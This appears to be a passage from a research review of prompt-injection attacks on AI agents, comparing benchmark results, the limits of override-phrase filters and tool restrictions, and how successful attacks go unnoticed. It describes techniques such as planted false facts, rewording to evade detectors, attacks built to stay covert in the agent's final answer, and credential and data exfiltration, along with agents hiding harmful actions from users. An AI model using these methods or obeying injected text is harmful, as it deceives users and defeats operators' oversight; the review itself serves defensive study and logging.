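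ContextLure's abstract gives a success rate of 67.4% on AgentDojo, but the results table gives 33.8%. The 67.4% matches the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack. The best earlier method in the same table had a success rate of 32.3%, so ContextLure improved on it by only 1.5 percentage points.

### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

Changing an injection's goal also changes its text and usually how much harm it would do. In StakeBench's similarity test, the attack that didn't involve a purchase was further from the user's task, but it may also have looked more suspicious. In the README tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 usually obeyed an instruction to list files but never one to delete the README. Neither goal was part of the user's task, so closeness to the task alone can't explain the difference.

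In Rashidi's test of injection timing, some of the scenarios where attacks failed involved actions that had little to do with the user's task, such as copying a stranger into a thank-you email. Rashidi didn't control for how closely the action was related to the task, and warns that the differences between types of scenario partly reflect how the tasks were designed.

Details of the setting can matter more than wording or fit with the user's task. In TRAP's paired comparison of 35 attacks on the same email task, changing a link to a button raised the success rate from 6% to 46% for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, and from 9% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

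Wording can also make an attacker's goal seem closer to the user's task than it is. In some attacks, TRAP changed at most a fifth of the text so that it mentioned the user's task, but kept the goal of getting a click that led to the same unwanted site. Across six models, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. This could support either explanation, since TRAP changed only the words but used them to suggest a better fit.

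Those results come from just two tasks, and on one of them, food delivery, the change made no difference to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and slightly lowered the attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1. The paper also calls these the two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with original success rates far below the benchmark's 25% average.

A better experiment would combine several wordings with several goals, keep the user's request and the injection's position the same, and count only the runs in which the agent read the injection. Zhang and colleagues came closest by changing only the planted claim, but they deliberately used only goals that fitted the task. Until someone varies both wording and fit, there is no sound basis for saying which matters more in general.

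### What this means for filters

A filter that looks for override phrases will catch much of the crude injection text on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections came from a small set of recurring templates. It would do much less against the attacks that work on agents. A filter that removed every override attack from TRAP and nothing else would have left 838 of the 948 successes.

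Filters that use a language model can recognise more than fixed phrases, but they too are better at spotting commands than false facts. In the task-tampering benchmark, DRIFT's filter cut the success rate of direct requests by 84% but that of false facts by 35%. The models had a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified manipulation in 69.2% of the direct requests it openly rejected, but did so much less often for false facts or misread records.

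Rewording the attacks did not change this pattern. Zhang and colleagues rewrote them to get past a separate detector, whose detection rate fell from 98.9% to 74.3% for direct requests and from 66.3% to 31.9% for false facts. With DRIFT's filter in place, the attacks' success rate went from 1.7% to 2.4% for direct requests and from 12.2% to 9.8% for false facts. The filter's performance depended more on what the text claimed than on how it was phrased, at least for rewrites aimed at a different detector.

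These filters are still worth having. DRIFT's filter reduced the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and with it agents completed 98.0% of tasks when there was no attack, slightly more than without it. In the ContextLure tests, one injection detector cut the strongest attack's success rate from 44.6% to 6.2%. But it would be a mistake to test a filter only on commands to abandon the task and assume it works as well on other injections.

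Restricting which tools the agent may use doesn't stop tampering, because tampering relies on tools that the task needs. Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a policy, lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 95.3% to 74.9%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest checking instead whether each important value, such as an amount or a recipient, comes from a source with the authority to set it. The closest existing design that they tested, CaMeL, tracks where values come from. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of their tasks.

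## How do attempts fail, or succeed, without anyone noticing?

When an agent pays the wrong refund because of a claim planted in a message, it may report only that it has settled the dispute. It may report the same thing if it read the claim and ignored it, or if it never opened the message. The user can't tell from the report which of these happened, and neither can an operator who keeps no other record.

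Injections fail quietly for five main reasons. The table shows what evidence each one leaves if the operator logs everything the model received and every tool call it made. The last row covers injections that succeed unnoticed, for comparison.

| What happened | Full log | User sees | Attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never received the text | The text is missing from the model's input | An ordinary answer | Nothing, or a visit to the page |
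| The model read the text and ignored it | The text is in the input, but no tool call relates to it | An ordinary answer, sometimes with a warning | Nothing, or a visit to the page |
| The agent started on the attacker's goal but didn't finish | Some tool calls serve the attacker, but the decisive one is missing or wrong | Often an ordinary answer | Nothing, or a partial sign such as a visit to a link |
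| A safeguard stopped the action | A tool call and a refusal, if the harness records refusals | A confirmation request, or an ordinary answer | Nothing |
| The run crashed or hit a limit | An error, with the last steps missing | An error message or an unfinished task | Nothing, unless the crash was the goal |
| The attack succeeded covertly | A completed tool call that the user didn't ask for | An ordinary answer | The stolen data or other result |

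### Failures that look like resistance

Even benchmarks can mix these cases up. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark whose harness failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks. The harness planted an attack only if the description of the attack's location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it ran the task with default content, which contained one crude attack, and still counted an attempt. The benchmark saved only percentages, so the mistake wasn't visible in its results.

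The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by this rule, the attack success rate was 21.7%. It fell to 1.2% when the agent also had to use the tool as the attacker intended. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 62.8% in the original benchmark and 0% in Shaw's corrected version, although it reached the planted text in 41 of 43 runs. Shaw warns that the corrected attacks were subtle, so the model might still obey a cruder one.

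Malla and Siby (2026) distinguished these cases better in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. They tested web agents working alone and in teams, and recorded separately whether an agent reached the planted text, whether the attack succeeded, and whether the agent warned the user. They labelled a run inconclusive if the agent neither reached the text nor gave a warning. In one test, a planted forum post tried to get a shopper's session credentials, which keep the shopper logged in. GPT-5.2 gave them away in 61% of all runs, but in 77% of the runs that reached the post.

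Some of the other failures in this test had nothing to do with security. The researchers read the logs of the GPT models' team runs and found that 22 of 26 failures happened because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool.

Models also differ in whether they tell the user about an attack. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs, GPT-5.4 in about 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. GPT-5.4 resisted about a third of the time, usually without telling the user. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark that scores safe outcomes and security awareness separately, found a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored above 95 for outcomes and below 25 for awareness on indirect injections.

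An attack can succeed even when the model warns the user, as with the page summaries that flagged an injection and obeyed it. Sonnet 4.6 gave away the session credentials in 32% of runs and failed to warn the user in only 6%, so in at least a quarter of all runs it both leaked the credentials and gave a warning. A late warning is still useful because the user can log out and end the session.

Attacks that stall or crash an agent are easy to misread. *Heads of Security* (2026) tests a defence on AgentDojo, stops any run that exceeds a token limit, and counts both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. A benchmark needs some rule for such runs, but this one counts an attack as a failure even if it kept the agent off its task until the limit was reached. In another of Malla and Siby's tests, the attacker tried to crash the run by making agents hand a task back and forth. This worked on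 GPT-5.2 in 83% of runs, without any warning. The only sign was an error from the model's API, which an operator might easily mistake for an ordinary bug.

### Agents that start and don't finish

The main evidence on unfinished compliance comes from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). *WASP* tested web agents on simple jobs, such as commenting on a post, using working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could post only what an ordinary user could. The researchers combined 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two forms of injection, for 84 tests per agent.

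The study measured attack success in two ways. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had switched from the user's task to the attacker's. A program then checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. The table shows results for five of the agents, run without a defensive system prompt. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

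| Model | Started on attacker's goal | Completed it | Completed, as a share of those started | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, with annotated screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% | 69.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 60.7% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Most of the attackers' goals took several steps, and the agents lost track before finishing. They were no better at legitimate tasks of similar difficulty. None of the agents tested completed more than 21% of a standard set of web tasks without injections.

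OpenAI's o1 started on the attacker's goal in 85.7% of the tests and completed the user's task in 70.2%, so it must have done both in at least 55.9%. In those runs, the user got the comment they had asked for and would have had to check a log to see what else the agent had been doing.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that these attacks no longer succeed against recent models. They also noticed that an agent could complete one of the original user tasks without reading the planted text, so a failed attack in that task might not mean the agent had resisted it. They changed the task so that the agent had to read the text, and they strengthened the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 then carried out the attacker's goal 17% of the time (±8 points) and completed 97% of the user's tasks, so in most of the successful attacks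 it must also have finished the user's task.

Running the same attacks on successively more capable agents is a better test of whether incompetence still protects them. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that operate a desktop computer and visit copies of websites. When GPT-4o started directly at the planted text, it attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. The gap was wider for harder attacks. GPT-4o completed more than 90% of attacks on the integrity of the user's data, such as deleting a file, which can take a single command. Stealing a file takes several steps, and GPT-4o attempted this in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the website, but succeeded in only 0% to 30%.

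The researchers later chose the 50 tasks where attacks had worked best and had several agents do them from the beginning. They then read the runs and sorted them by outcome. Operator, in the first two rows, was OpenAI's computer-use agent.

| Agent | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Started, didn't finish | Ended suddenly | Detected it | Stopped by a check | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
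| Operator | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 5 |
| Operator, every check approved | 11 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

(The row for Opus 4.5 covers 46 tasks. The row for Sonnet 4.5 adds up to only 47, although its success rate is out of 50.)

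Sonnet 3.7 reached the planted text in 35 tasks and pursued the attacker's goal in 32 of them (91%). Opus 4.5 reached it in 44 and pursued the goal in 39 (89%). Although these rates are similar, the attack success rate rose from 50% with Sonnet 3.7 to 83% with Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.5 was better at finding the page and completing the attacker's task.

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recognised the injection in half of the tasks and carried it out in the other half. Incompetence no longer protected the model from these attacks, so an attack failed only when the model recognised it. The recognition took place in the model's reasoning, so an operator who logs reasoning could count these cases.

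A safeguard can hide what the model would otherwise do. With Operator's checks working, 5 attacks succeeded, but 21 did when the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything. If logs of the first test left out blocked actions, the model would appear to rarely obey injections.

### Successes that leave no sign in the answer

AgentDojo counts an injection as successful regardless of what the agent tells the user afterwards. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) divides these successes into two groups. The covert success rate is the share of all attempts in which the injection succeeds and the agent's final answer doesn't reveal it. The overt success rate is the share in which the injection succeeds but the final answer reveals it, for example by mentioning a changed password. The two add up to the usual attack success rate.

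The researchers ran four models on all 949 of AgentDojo's pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, and used GPT-4o to judge the final answers. The table compares AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack with a new one they designed to stay hidden, both tested without any defence.

| Model | AgentDojo's attack: all successes | Covert | Covert share | New attack: all successes | Covert | Covert share |
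|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

The new attack had the highest covert success rate on every model. But on three of the four, a smaller share of its successes was covert than with AgentDojo's own attack, so it produced more covert successes there only because it succeeded more often. More worrying for operators, at least half of the successes of an ordinary, two-year-old attack were covert, although nobody had designed it to be.

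The total success rate is a poor guide to how many attacks a user could notice. Another published attack succeeded against Llama 32.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the new one, but its covert success rate was 2.6%, compared with 23.8% for the new attack.

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of the existing attacks to find out what separates covert successes from overt ones. After carrying out the injection, the agent went back to the user's task in 67.7% of covert successes and went straight to its final answer in 70.9% of overt ones. Their explanation is that the agent's answer tends to describe whatever it did last. An agent that stops after changing a password reports the new password, while one that goes on to add up the user's spending reports the total.

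Nearly a third of the covert successes were exceptions to this pattern, because the agent didn't return to the user's task. When the researchers made agents return more often in further tests, the covert success rate rose for every attack. This supports a causal link, although the same change also made more of the attacks succeed.

A defence can reduce the number of successful attacks and still leave mostly covert ones. Task Shield, which blocks tool calls that don't seem to serve the user's task, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attack on Gemini from 41.8% to 12.3%. About 94% of the remaining successes were covert, compared with 83% without the defence. The covert share also rose on Qwen but hardly changed on GPT-4o mini.

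The judge, GPT-4o, appears reliable on average. In a sample of 500 successful runs, it labelled 198 as covert, and human reviewers labelled 201. Disagreements about individual runs could cancel out in these totals.

More importantly, "covert" refers only to the text of the final answer, so a user might still find the attacker's email in their sent folder or notice that the agent had done the job badly. Under AgentDojo's attack, Qwen completed 55% of user tasks, compared with 90% normally. The study also covers only single requests to agents that show the user nothing but the answer, and all four models date from 2025 or earlier.

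There is little evidence on newer models. In Shaw's tests, one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, and the agent told the user only that the requested task was complete. In the Arena, where attackers usually had to try to conceal the attack, about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions were concealed. Concealment may therefore be harder with stronger models, but it does happen.

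### What silence is worth as evidence

An operator might reasonably point out that no customer has ever complained about an injection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 injections succeed against the operator's customers in a year. The answer reveals one in five of them, and one in four of the customers who could notice it complains. Each success then has a 5% chance of leading to a complaint, and the chance of no complaints at all is

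(1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.36

So there is more than a one-in-three chance that the operator would hear nothing. The lack of complaints is some evidence that there weren't hundreds of successful attempts, but hardly any evidence that there weren't a few.

Better evidence has to come from logs. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes an attack in which the page looked like ordinary information about a service while the agent sent private data to the attacker in a web request. The user had nothing to complain about, but a record of outgoing requests would have contained the address. To tell all the cases apart, an operator needs to keep several things for each run:

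- The text the model received, after any conversion, to separate resistance from non-encounters.
- Every tool call, with its full details and result. The name of the tool isn't enough, as the drop from 21.7% to 1.2% in Shaw's audit shows.
- Every action that a safeguard blocked, and which safeguard blocked it. Otherwise a blocked attack looks like one the agent never attempted.
- How the run ended, including errors and limits.
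- The final answer, which shows whether a success was covert.

Shaw's test harness saves all of these. It also distinguishes a secure model from one that can't act. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten trivial tool tasks, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable instead of giving it a low attack success rate that would make it look secure.

Even with complete logs, someone still has to recognise the planted text among everything else the model read, which is hard if it looks like an ordinary business record. And some successful attacks, such as those that change a refund amount or raise a CV's rating, involve no action that would look suspicious in a log.

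Telling users more about what the agent did would also help, as long as the hijacked agent doesn't write the account. The harness could list every message sent, file changed and payment made, using the record of tool calls. This would expose many covert successes in email and banking, where users know what they asked for. It would be less useful for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour. Shaw also suggests judging a defence partly by whether it reports the attacks it blocks to the operator.

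Public data from operators gives little indication of how often injections fail or succeed. OpenAI and Google describe their protections without saying how many attacks each one stops, and security companies' counts of detected injections cover only attempts, not outcomes. Operators could publish more useful data by reporting how many injections reached the model over some period, and how many it ignored, how many it began to follow, how many the safeguards blocked and how many succeeded. They would also need to explain how they found these injections, because the counts would omit any attacks that nobody recognised.
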